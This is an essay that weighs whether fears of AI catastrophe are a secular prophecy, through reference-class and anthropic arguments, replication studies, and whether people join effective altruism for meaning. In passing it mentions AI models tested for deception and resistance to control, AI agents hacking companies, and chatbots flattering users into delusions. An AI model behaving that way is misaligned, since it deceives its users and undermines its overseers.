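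Some pessimists do write about the new world and the new bodies. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants people to live far longer and settle other galaxies, and thinks a superintelligence that shared human values could help. Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings don't depend on any such hope. Even for Yudkowsky, the happy ending isn't guaranteed, and that guarantee is what made an apocalypse comforting. Domenico Agostini, who studies apocalyptic literature, says in *AI Apocalypse?* that "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative." God was promising persecuted people a better world. In a 2022 book excerpted in ThePrint, Geraci draws a related contrast within the Cold War. Scientists and film-makers feared a world-ending conflict, whereas some believers thought the coming kingdom justified and even required one. People who want to stop AI from killing everyone are like the scientists in this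 respect.

A looser definition of millenarianism does include people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, applies the term to any belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. That definition would also include anyone who feared in 1962 that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity.

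### The visitors in robes

The best-known version of the comparison is *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words. Cegłowski asks the audience to imagine that people in robes and beads come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. Someone who judges the arguments on their merits, which Cegłowski calls the inside view, ought to join. On the outside view, which considers only the form and setting, the visitors are probably a cult, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

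Cegłowski thinks AI risk looks bad to an outsider, in part because it resembles a religion. Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he says that believers imagine building a being that is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil. In his view, this gives committed atheists the comforts of faith without first having to believe in God. He also sees the same urgency as in a religion and the same need for money. He counts four routes to immortality, including medical nanotechnology and a simulation whose operators have kept backups.

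The story of the robes rests on a sensible rule, that someone who is convinced by contradictory arguments learns nothing from feeling convinced and does better to ignore the feeling. Cegłowski borrows the rule from the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that every crank history he read convinced him, including ones that contradicted each other. Many people without technical training are in the same position with arguments about AI.

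The outside view, which judges a belief by how its believers behave rather than by their arguments, only works if the behavior it looks for tends to be more common among people who are wrong. Speaking in unison is such a sign, because it suggests that a group would believe the same thing whatever the evidence, but AI pessimists often disagree in public about dates, mechanisms and whether to work for AI companies. Urgency, high stakes and appeals for money are poor signs of error, since a flood warning has the first two and a cancer charity has all three.

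Besides taking the outside view, Cegłowski spends much of his talk on the substance of the case for AI risk, and some of his objections hold up. He argues that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep increasing, and that being clever doesn't give you power over others. His example is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Other objections are out of date. Cegłowski expected that a young AI would have to learn from people at human speed, possibly for decades, but companies now train their models in months. He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", which was fair in 2016. Researchers now test real models for deception and for resistance to control, and in 2026 AI agents hacked outside companies.

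### TESCREAL and the "clash of eschatologies"

A critic can still say that optimists and pessimists belong to one faith, even if optimists fit Geraci's pattern and pessimists fit it only partly. Émile Torres holds roughly this view, and uses the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about the singularity, and cosmists expect humans to merge with technology and spread through space. Extropianism was a 1990s movement with much the same hopes as cosmism.

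DAIR's project page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents the paper that introduced the acronym as an attempt to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to twentieth-century eugenics. Religion is not the paper's main subject, and the comparison with Christianity is clearest in what Torres told Religion News Service. Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture, visions of an AI catastrophe to final judgment, and freezing the dead until technology can revive them to resurrection. On this account, pessimists and those who want to speed AI up are having a "clash of eschatologies" inside one secular religion. Both want a civilisation spread across the galaxies, but they disagree about when it is safe to build the machines.

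In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants part of this. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will matter enormously. Similarly, a medieval peasant watching Republicans and Democrats would notice that they all believe in voting. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful when it gives outsiders the name they need for such shared assumptions.

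Brennan objects that Torres often treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs held by everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman. Torres has said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't count as TESCREALists. That narrows the claim but doesn't address people who fear AI and reject the other beliefs. Brennan answers the "secular religion" charge by saying that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if this is enough to make a religion, "I'm all for religion."

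Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL thesis polemical and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. He also says few scholars have engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack people who disagree. Torres answers that the concept is new, that more people are using it, and that a movement this dangerous is worth being upset about. Lazar's point about omissions matters much more than this exchange to whether the thesis is true. For instance, I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on any of the seven ideologies.

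Torres, one of the people who have pressed the religious comparison hardest, also expects any attempt to reach the promised utopia to end in human extinction. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's warning because it sounds like a prophecy would therefore have to dismiss Torres's too.

### The argument from past failures

The step from "this resembles a prophecy" to "this is probably false" needs an argument. The clearest version comes from inside effective altruism. Ryan Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. If people prepare, they will have heaven on earth. If they don't, they will all die. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, and gives arguments of that form a weight very close to zero. Laid out in steps,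 the reasoning is:

1. People have predicted the end of the world, or the coming of a godlike being, many times, and they have always been wrong.
2. The warning about AI is a prediction of this kind.
3. Unless there is special evidence for it, a prediction deserves about as much belief as the record of its kind supports.
4. So, without special evidence, the warning about AI deserves very little belief.

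*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must show how the prediction differs from the failed ones and why that difference makes it credible. According to the essay, climate scientists meet this standard. In a review of climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all 17 correctly projected warming, and ten got the rate about right. The student argues that AI researchers don't meet the standard because they have promised too much since the 1950s. A British government review found widespread disappointment with the field in 1973, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, on which the government spent $850 million, ended in 1992 "with a whimper". The student concludes that Toby Ord was wrong to put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% for AI and only 0.1% for climate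 change.

The "kind" in these arguments is what forecasters call a reference class, the set of past cases compared with a new case to estimate its probability. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to calculate that estimate. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and they keep the estimate above zero even if the event has never happened.

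Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. With 200 failures and no successes, the rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%, which is a twentieth of Ord's figure.

Even if one accepts this number, it doesn't justify ignoring the danger. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 202 chance that everyone dies comes to about 40 million expected deaths. Special evidence, which Briggs allows for, can also change the number quickly. A probability of 1/202 means odds of 1 to 201. If someone finds evidence that is 20 times likelier if the warning is true than if it is false, the odds become 20 to 201, a probability of about 9%, which is close to Ord's estimate. The real dispute is whether the evidence about AI is that strong, as people who worry about AI believe and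 their critics deny.

### How many failures, and of what kind

The figure of 200 also overstates the number of independent trials. Laplace's rule treats each prediction as independent, like a coin toss, but many of the prophets on the list based their predictions on the same few chapters of the Bible. If their predictions amount to 20 independent attempts, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. Nobody knows the right number, and the result is about nine times higher with 20 than with 200.

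Although the world has never ended, some societies have been destroyed. Spanish forces with better weapons landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec empire fell two years later. An Aztec who dismissed scouts' reports of the landing because the priests' warnings about the sun had so often been wrong would have been using the wrong reference class.

Which class the AI warning belongs to is the weakest point in the argument. Briggs sorts predictions by their story: a powerful being is coming, and our conduct now decides between paradise and death. One could also sort them by how people arrived at them. Most predictions on Thelot's list come from scripture or revelation. The AI warning comes from claims about how machines learn and what they would do, which may be wrong but which other people can examine. Here are some warnings that came from technical reasoning:

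| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| An atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire (1940s) | Physicists calculated that it would not, and it did not |
| Hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s (1968) | Harvests grew, and famines killed far fewer |
| Gases in spray cans and refrigerators will destroy the ozone layer (1974) | Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, governments agreed to cut the gases in 1987, and the layer is recovering |
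| Computers will fail when the year 2000 begins (1990s) | Few did, after very costly repairs; people still argue about how many repairs were necessary |
| A new virus will cause a pandemic (before 2020) | Covid-19 led to about 15 million deaths in its first two years |
| Nuclear war will destroy civilisation (since the 1940s) | It has not happened, though there have been close calls |

The ozone and pandemic warnings were right about the danger, and the famine and atmosphere warnings were wrong. The other two are unsettled. With two correct warnings in four settled cases, Laplace's rule gives 3/6, or 50%. This is no better an estimate than 0.5%, because I could have listed other cases, and none of these dangers killed everyone. But both estimates come from the same rule, and they differ by a factor of 100 only because the lists of cases differ.

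Critics can reasonably object that technical forecasters also have a history of false alarms. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI in one series, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." Human Progress compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted famine in 1968. This is a better comparison than one with a preacher, because Ehrlich was a scientist who based his prediction on a mechanism. He was confident and badly wrong, partly because he underestimated how farmers and plant breeders would respond. AI pessimists might similarly be underestimating researchers' ability to make AI safe.

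However, Palladium's series counts a disaster that hasn't happened as a failed prediction. This is misleading because a count of past doomsday predictions can't distinguish false warnings from those that helped prevent a disaster. The ozone disaster was averted because people believed the warning. Similarly, in the Bible's Book of Jonah, Nineveh survives because its people listen.

Cegłowski opens the Idle Words talk with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The Los Alamos physicists calculated whether the reaction would sustain itself, rather than dismissing the fear on the grounds that predictions of the end of the world are always wrong. They found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski adds that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparable theory of how an advanced AI will behave, so confidence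 is hard to justify for pessimists and optimists alike.

Most of the failed predictions the student cites from AI researchers were promises that useful machines would come soon, so they show only that the field used to be too optimistic about the speed of progress. One reader replied that more recent forecasts had mostly erred the other way, with machines winning at Go and passing tests earlier than expected, and the student agreed that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. Another reader, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, pointed out that the essay judges climate science by its intermediate predictions, such as temperatures, but AI by its final prediction. Neither field's worst case has happened, and both have made successful intermediate predictions.

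### Why nobody sees a successful prediction

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to Briggs, concludes that we can learn very little from the perfect record of failure. It relies on the "anthropic shadow", an idea from the researchers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who argue that people will underestimate any risk that would have prevented them from existing.

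Suppose there are 1,000 safe worlds, where predictions of extinction never come true, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each prediction has a 1% chance of coming true. After 200 predictions, people survive in all the safe worlds and in about 134 of the dangerous ones, since 0.99^200 is about 0.134. Historians in every surviving world would count 200 failed predictions. The idea is therefore partly right, because the record looks the same whether the world is safe or dangerous.

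The record of survival still seems to be some evidence of safety. Dangerous worlds were half the total at the start but are only 134 of the 1,134 that survive, or 12%, so an inhabitant who knows these figures should conclude that their world is probably safe. A reader of the essay made much the same objection, using a biased coin and a tile that someone paints red if the coin ever lands heads. People whose tile is still blue have seen fewer heads than average, yet they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. The essayist replied that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters, and I can't see why it should change the arithmetic. But past survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time, so humanity's survival of 200 prophecies is almost no evidence about a machine that nobody had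 yet built.

### What happens when the date passes

Critics often add that believers won't learn from a failed prophecy. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had told a small group of followers that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger's team joined the group undercover. According to the book, when neither flood nor saucers came, members who had avoided publicity became more convinced and began looking for converts. Festinger's explanation was that they felt cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and that winning converts would make the failure easier to bear.

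Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives and found that the book's central claims were false. The group it describes had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. Afterwards most members soon gave up the belief, and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the observers made up psychic messages. Kelly's findings don't rule out that some believers hold on to their faith more firmly after a prophecy fails. Some followers of the preacher William Miller, who expected Christ's return in 1844, went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. But the group in *When Prophecy Fails* is the most famous example of people becoming more devout because a prophecy failed, and Kelly's findings make it a poor basis for predicting how AI pessimists will behave.

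Their behaviour so far is a better guide. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. The columnist Ross Douthat (2025) titled his interview with Kokotajlo *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Over the following months the group moved its forecasts later by some years. Then, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, it moved them sharply earlier. All the forecasters who contributed to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate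 that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

Prophets typically postpone the date after it has passed. Kokotajlo's group revised its forecast before any deadline, in both directions, and gave reasons that others can dispute, as forecasters should. The size of the swings is still a reason for caution, because an estimate that moves by years and back within 20 months was never very firm. The forecast is also about AI's capabilities, and it could come true without anyone being harmed.

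Some of these predictions will soon be easy to check. If 2027 ends with no such AI and no deliberate slowdown, that will count against the group. Human Progress quotes Yudkowsky as saying that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", and most of those children will start kindergarten in 2027 or 2028. Their survival should lower confidence in his reasons for thinking the odds were so poor, though it would not refute him, since he gave them a fair chance of surviving.

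*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, suggests why some people might stay frightened regardless. It describes people who carry an old, unsoothed horror that affects how they see everything. When others agree with them that everything is terrible, they feel heard but not comforted, so they have to cry louder. This is a guess about unnamed people, but one could check whether they fail to calm down at good news, as it implies. The AI Futures Project did push its dates back when progress looked slower, so the description doesn't seem to fit its forecasters.

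### Arguments or a worldview

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel makes a subtler criticism that doesn't mention prophecy. Samuel discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everybody. Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent". Samuel found the book persuasive, then was also persuaded by the opposing case that AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, can usually weigh two arguments side by side but could not do so here. Samuel's explanation is that each side has a worldview in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values support one another, so the whole looks coherent and a flaw in one part can go unnoticed.

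A pessimist may interpret an AI's politeness as a sign that it is hiding its goals, while someone who thinks AI is normal technology takes the politeness at face value. If no behaviour could ever count as evidence of lower risk, the pessimist's view is untestable, and Andreessen's complaint about it would be justified.

But Samuel says that the people who think AI is normal technology also have a worldview, so the essay's title applies equally to them. People with a worldview can still make arguments, and Yudkowsky and Soares do. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them on enormous amounts of text, instead of designing them piece by piece; that nobody therefore understands what goes on inside them; that training can produce behaviour no one wanted, such as chatbots that flatter people into delusions; and that a system far more intelligent than people, with goals of its own,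 would defeat them. A reader can accept the first three claims and reject the last. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, optimists and pessimists also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and evidence can narrow such disagreements.

Samuel's suspicion is most useful against the 95% estimate of doom. If the case for doom needs five independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to be about 99% likely. Soares has argued that the structure is the reverse, because a superintelligence can go wrong in many ways and survival needs a long list of things to go right. Whether he is right depends on how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals and how many chances people get to correct their mistakes.

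## The need for meaning as a reason for joining

Some critics think people join effective altruism and the AI safety movement because their lives lack meaning and the movement supplies it. Some members and former members say something like this happened to them, and there is little reason to doubt them, but it is much harder to tell how common their experience is. People's reasons for joining also don't determine whether AI will kill everyone, which depends on how AI systems behave.

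### What would count as evidence

Psychologists usually divide meaning in life into coherence (one's life makes sense), purpose (one has aims worth pursuing) and significance (one's life matters). EA can supply all three by giving its members a ranking of the world's problems, advice on what to do about them, and estimates of how many lives a donation saves.

A movement can give people meaning without that being why they joined. Many nurses find meaning in nursing, and some of them chose it for the steady pay. The claim that people join out of a need for meaning implies that some members would not have joined if their lives had already felt meaningful enough. If so, people who lack meaning should be more likely to join than similar people who have it. Members with the greatest need should be the most committed, and members who find meaning elsewhere, such as in a marriage or a church, should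 tend to leave.

Looking only at members cannot show whether people who lack meaning are more likely to join, because that also depends on how many non-members lack it. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 students at a university feel that their lives lack meaning, and that 50 students join the local EA group, 20 of them from those 2,000. Then 1% of the students who lack meaning have joined, against just under 0.4% of the others. Students who lack meaning are nearly three times as likely to join, even though they make up less than half of the group. If they had joined at the lower rate, only seven or eight of them would be in the group, so the need for meaning explains at most about a quarter of its membership.

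### People who lost a religion first

The idea that people join out of a need for meaning best fits those who gave up a faith and then found something else. Émile Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after an evangelical upbringing. By the early 2010s, Torres was writing about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of transhumanism's best-known figures, but now claims the title of "ardent apostate", according to Religion News Service. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, a former Bible school student, describes a similar attraction in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. Ray Kurzweil's predictions had a "totemic power" for her.

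Tara Isabella Burton tells a third such story in *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), a report on people who have left the rationalist community for something more spiritual. A pastor's son whom Burton calls Vogel lost his faith as a teenager and had a vision of God "being sacrificed on the altar of truth". Ordinary secular life seemed to him just as full of unexamined dogma. He moved to Seattle, worked as a janitor and ended up running a rationalist reading group.

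In each case the loss came before the new belief, as we would expect if people join because they need meaning. However, Torres and O'Gieblyn describe transhumanism, and Vogel's group met to discuss rationality. None of the three explains a decision to give to malaria charities or to work on AI safety.

Former believers are also common. Psychologists surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong and found that 21% had once been religious but no longer were. If EA has 20,000 members and recruits without regard to religious past, about 4,000 members will be former believers. We should therefore expect a few stories like Vogel's even if losing a religion doesn't make people more likely to join.

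### Effective altruists on their own motives

*Making meaning better*, by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher known for forecasting when AI will transform the world, is unusually useful because it covers staying in EA as well as joining. Cotra recalls finding EA in high school and treating its main texts as "pretty much the literal word of God". The idea that she could save several babies a year with a modest part of her future income felt astonishingly meaningful, and she rebuilt her life around it. That feeling later faded. She found that the most important cause was obscure and full of open questions, and she came to have serious reservations about almost every leader and organisation she would once have followed without question. Emails and office politics occupied her thoughts. She kept working anyway, and thinks her impact grew a great deal over the same years.

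The beginning of Cotra's story fits fairly well with the claim that people join because they need meaning. She doesn't remember feeling that life was meaningless, because she found EA before she could. But she now thinks she probably craves purpose far more than most people do, and that her younger self, who thought the idea of craving purpose was nonsense, was like a fish that didn't believe in water.

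If the need for meaning had been all that kept her in EA, she should have left when she ran low on meaning. Instead she took a few months off in 2024, in large part to refill what she calls her "meaning tank", and then went back. She now gets more of her meaning from writing, from music and ritual in groups, and from doing things for friends. A critic could answer that she stayed because she had a career in the field by then, and careers are hard to leave. One essay can't settle which explanation is right.

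In a 2022 Twitter thread quoted in Vesa Hautala's *Is Effective Altruism Totalizing?*, Kerry Vaughan, who was active in EA from 2014 to 2019, claimed that EA is the "provider of meaning" in most effective altruists' lives. Vaughan argued that most people need several kinds of meaning, but that nothing in EA limits how much can be asked of them, so friends, hobbies and family give way whenever they compete with being a better effective altruist.

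This testimony comes from someone who knew many members, but it mostly concerns what happens after people join. Vaughan also wrote that members "were bright, energetic, dynamic people when they got involved" and that their spark slowly faded. They don't sound like people who arrived with empty lives, which suggests that joining can create the need for meaning. Someone who quits a choir and loses touch with old friends to do more good will come to depend on EA for meaning, however little they needed it at first. So even if researchers found that the most committed members had the fewest other sources of meaning, they would still have to find out whether members lacked those sources before they joined or lost them afterward.

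Hautala, who writes for a group of Christian effective altruists, replies that many movements offer a cause that can take over a person's life, and that EA is unusual mainly for its idea of maximising. Hautala thinks EA does take over some people's lives, but that this depends on how they engage with it. In Hautala's view, a Christian who made EA their main source of meaning would be guilty of idolatry, because that place belongs to God. Christian members like Hautala are hard to explain by a need for meaning, because they already had a source of it when they took up EA.

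Michael Nielsen (2022), a physicist and writer outside EA who has many friends in it, calls its central principle "highly orienting and meaning-giving". He thinks EA is more than a fashion or a result of the money that had poured into it, because so many members are sincere and have found great conviction in it. He also thinks it attracts people partly by taking away choice. Modern people can choose nearly everything about their lives, which is bewildering, and EA replaces much of that choice with a duty and a community that helps them carry it out.

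Nielsen's explanation fits the age at which people join. Respondents to the EA community's 2022 survey had first got involved at a median age of 24, when many people are deciding what to do with their lives. But people that age also have few commitments to give up, so they would be likely to take up a demanding cause even if choice didn't trouble them.

### Leaving because the meaning ran out

Two former staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes the movement, told Burton about a different problem. One, whom the article doesn't name, called the job the "most exciting time of my career by quite a lot", but came to feel that EA had made many people less vibrant and fitted them into a slightly soulless bureaucracy. The other, Tyler Alterman, the centre's former director of growth, compares his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". He gave up creative work as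 useless and judged possible friends by whether they would make good allies against existential risk. After depression and a stress-related illness had left him unable to work for years, he decided that he couldn't function without the things he had given up.

Both men found EA thrilling at first, as we would expect if people join because they need meaning. They left because EA didn't give them enough of it, not because they had found it elsewhere, and Alterman looked for it afterwards. This shows that people need meaning to stay in EA, which is a weaker claim than that they join to find it.

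Leah Libresco Sargeant, who once worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, found meaning in the Catholic faith and writes regularly about how rationalism led her to it. She told Burton that rationalists called unexplained spiritual cravings "pica", the medical term for eating dirt or other things that aren't food, often because of a missing nutrient. Rationalists thus had their own version of the claim that an unmet need draws people to a movement, and they applied it to religion.

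In *Leaning into EA disillusionment* (2022), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes how members become disillusioned, drawing on at least a handful of people she knows. She says newcomers who fall in love with EA often start in one of two ways. Some feel "a total lack of meaning and purpose". Others feel overwhelmed by the world's problems and can't understand why nobody around them is trying to work out how best to help. Only the first group fits the claim that people join because they need meaning. The second group joined for roughly the reason that EA groups themselves would give. Toner doesn't estimate how many people belong to each.

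The best evidence from any individual that people join out of a need for meaning may be the account of one reader of Toner's essay. Over a decade, this reader was drawn to demanding circles, first social justice groups, then EA, then academic debates in economics, and became disillusioned with each. The reader concluded, "The common denominator in my disillusionment was me". If a person moves between causes that have little in common except their demands, something in the person probably explains the attraction better than the arguments for any one cause do.

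### Why these stories are a skewed sample

Toner says that most disillusioned members drift away without explaining why, because by then they have no energy left to argue with the movement. The few who do write about leaving are unlikely to be typical. Burton was also looking for people who had turned from rationalism towards ritual and spirituality, so the article featured people who talked about meaning and left out anyone who had stopped giving for a practical reason, such as a mortgage.

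Essays about why people joined can give a badly distorted view of members' motives, because some members are more likely than others to write them. Suppose one member in ten joined for meaning, and that these members are ten times as likely as the others to publish such an essay. They will then write just over half of the essays. People who have left a movement also often revise their view of why they joined, while those who stayed are tempted to remember being persuaded by an argument.

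### Therapy for the giver

Writing in The New Atlantis in 2024, the essayist Ari Schulman argues from EA's texts and habits, rather than from members' accounts of themselves, that the movement is a kind of therapy. Schulman begins with Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, in which Singer says that if we accept any principle of "impartiality, universalizability, equality, or whatever", we can't favour people because they are near. Schulman takes the "or whatever" to show that Singer was not really trying to solve the problem of ethics. Schulman adds that Singer's later writing is full of contempt for sentimental giving, and that rationalists constantly catch one another in biases, of which one LessWrong post lists 140.

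Schulman concludes that what effective altruists are doing "is not philosophy; it is therapy". They want to cleanse themselves of sentiment and partiality, and to live among others trying to do the same. These are real needs, and Schulman says the movement performs "a work of mercy" by meeting them. But a philosophy of giving that promised to attend only to others' needs has then become "another form of self-help".

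The weakest part of Schulman's argument is the reading of Singer. Philosophers often leave a premise open when their conclusion follows from every version of it, and this doesn't mean they have lost interest in the question. Schulman also treats EA and rationalism as nearly the same thing, and takes much of the evidence about habits from LessWrong, which many donors to malaria charities have never read.

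Even if EA meets a need for meaning, that need may not be what drives it. Schulman shows, at most, that EA gives its members a discipline and a community. A church choir does that too, but some people join for the music. If the need for meaning drove EA, one would expect effective altruists to choose causes for how giving to them feels. Schulman's own figures suggest otherwise. The Against Malaria Foundation took in $58 million in a year and the American Cancer Society $658 million, partly because donors in rich countries are more likely to know someone with cancer. Effective altruists mostly choose to fund malaria nets, and some fund shrimp welfare.

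Schulman could answer that resisting sentiment is what makes the giving therapeutic for these people. That may be true of some of them, but if soft-hearted and hard-headed giving both show that donors are serving their own feelings, then no kind of giving could count against the theory. A better test would be whether people continue after the therapy stops working, as Cotra did. Schulman also grants that for some effective altruists the movement is only about helping more people, so the disagreement is partly over how many such people there are.

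### Habits that outlast a religion

Research on former believers offers a rival explanation of stories like Torres's. In *Religious residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who were currently, formerly or never religious to see whether those who leave a religion keep some of its habits.

*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Emma Young, 2020) describes the three studies. In the first, with 3,071 people, current believers rated themselves the most helpful, followed by former believers and then people who had never believed. In the second, 1,626 participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Current believers gave the most, followed by former believers and then those who had never believed. The third used yearly surveys of a total of 31,604 New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. People who lost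 their religion were much more likely to continue volunteering than to stop.

Someone who grew up in a church that expected tithes might take EA's 10% pledge out of habit rather than a need for meaning. If habit is the reason, former believers should give more than other people whether or not they join EA, and a monthly donation to a charity should satisfy them. If they need meaning, they should be especially drawn to the parts of EA that involve most of a person's life, such as shared houses and full-time work for the cause.

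The evidence for habit also has weaknesses. Young points out that participants in the first two studies answered questions about religion before their generosity was measured, and that these questions may have reminded believers and former believers of how they ought to behave. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely, because the participants also answered many other questions. *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, a study of 766 Spaniards who played games with real money, found no difference in generosity between two groups of non-religious people, and takes this as evidence against the idea that parents pass on such values. But only about 230 of the Spaniards had no religion, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

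### Belief under threat

Other psychologists have tested whether secular beliefs comfort people as religion is supposed to. If so, people should hold these beliefs more strongly when they feel frightened or powerless. Rutjens (2012), in *Start making sense*, studied belief in human progress, and Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific faith*, studied belief in science as the best or only route to knowledge.

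| Study | People | What differed between the groups | Average with the threat, and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutjens, first study | 36 | Remembering an event they couldn't control, or one they could | Rating of a writer who called progress an illusion: 4.42 and 5.63 out of 9 |
| Rutjens, second study | 155 | Giving reasons why the future is uncontrollable, or controllable | Rating of the same writer: 4.06 and 5.01 out of 9 |
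| Rutjens, third study | 43 | Sitting on an aeroplane, or on a university campus | Belief in progress: 4.13 and 3.41 out of 7 |
| Farias and colleagues, first study | 100 | Rowers about to race, or at a training session | Belief in science: 4.03 and 3.54 out of 6 |
| Farias and colleagues, second study | 60 | Writing about their own death, or about dental pain | Belief in science: 3.94 and 3.41 out of 6 |

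All five results go in the expected direction. In the second study, half of the participants instead rated a writer who criticised the Dutch railways, and feeling powerless did not affect their ratings, which suggests that the effect was not just bad temper. But the studies were small, and two of them compared existing groups instead of assigning people at random. The third study had 25 passengers and 18 students on campus, and people on their way to a holiday may think better of the future for other reasons.

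Related findings have not replicated well. Rutjens built on a 2008 experiment, with about nine people in each group, in which people who remembered lacking control expressed more belief in a controlling God. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found moderate to strong evidence that the effect was absent. They did find that, among Americans but not the Dutch, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more in such a God.

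Reminders of death, which Farias and colleagues used in their second study, have also replicated poorly. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and failed to reproduce a classic finding that such reminders make people defend their view of the world. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In a *Registered Replication Report* with 3,447 participants, researchers at 22 laboratories did get people to think about death, but that doesn't show that thinking about death changes what anyone believes. These replications tested related effects, not belief in progress or science, so they weaken the case for Rutjens's and Farias's results but don't refute them.

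Farias and Newheiser later tested whether the belief actually helps. They had 51 religious people and 49 non-religious scientists give a speech to three judges, a standard way of causing stress. Beforehand, some wrote about what their religion or science meant to them, and others about their favourite season. Dolan (2019) reports in *Reflecting on religious and scientific beliefs does not appear to buffer* that the first group was just as stressed as the second. The researchers suggested that religious practice and the support of other people may be what helps believers. If so, belonging to a group like EA could comfort people even if its ideas alone do not.

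Even if all these experiments were sound, they would be weak evidence about why people join EA. They recorded shifts of about half a point to a point on a questionnaire within minutes, whereas joining EA can mean changing career. Belief in progress is also comforting, unlike the belief that AI may soon kill everyone. A frightening cause can still give people purpose, as wars do, but that is different from comfort, and none of these researchers tested that possibility.

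### What surveys show about religion

Willem Sleegers and David Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 79.81% of 3,567 respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, which they describe as similar to the 86% in 2019. This share is high even for young people. Catholic News Agency (2025) reports that 42% of American millennials and 46% of Generation Z did not identify with a religion in 2024. The gap is probably smaller in Europe. In a 2024 poll from Gallup Pakistan (2025), 50% of people in the United Kingdom and 59% in Sweden called themselves "not a religious person". The full non-religious share is higher, because convinced atheists had a separate answer.

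None of these comparison groups has as high a proportion of graduates as EA does, and American atheists and agnostics are more likely than average to have a degree. This matters a good deal when estimating how much more likely non-religious people are to join. If 80% of EA's members are non-religious, then non-religious people are about five times as likely to join as religious people if they make up 45% of potential recruits, but less than three times as likely if they make up 60%.

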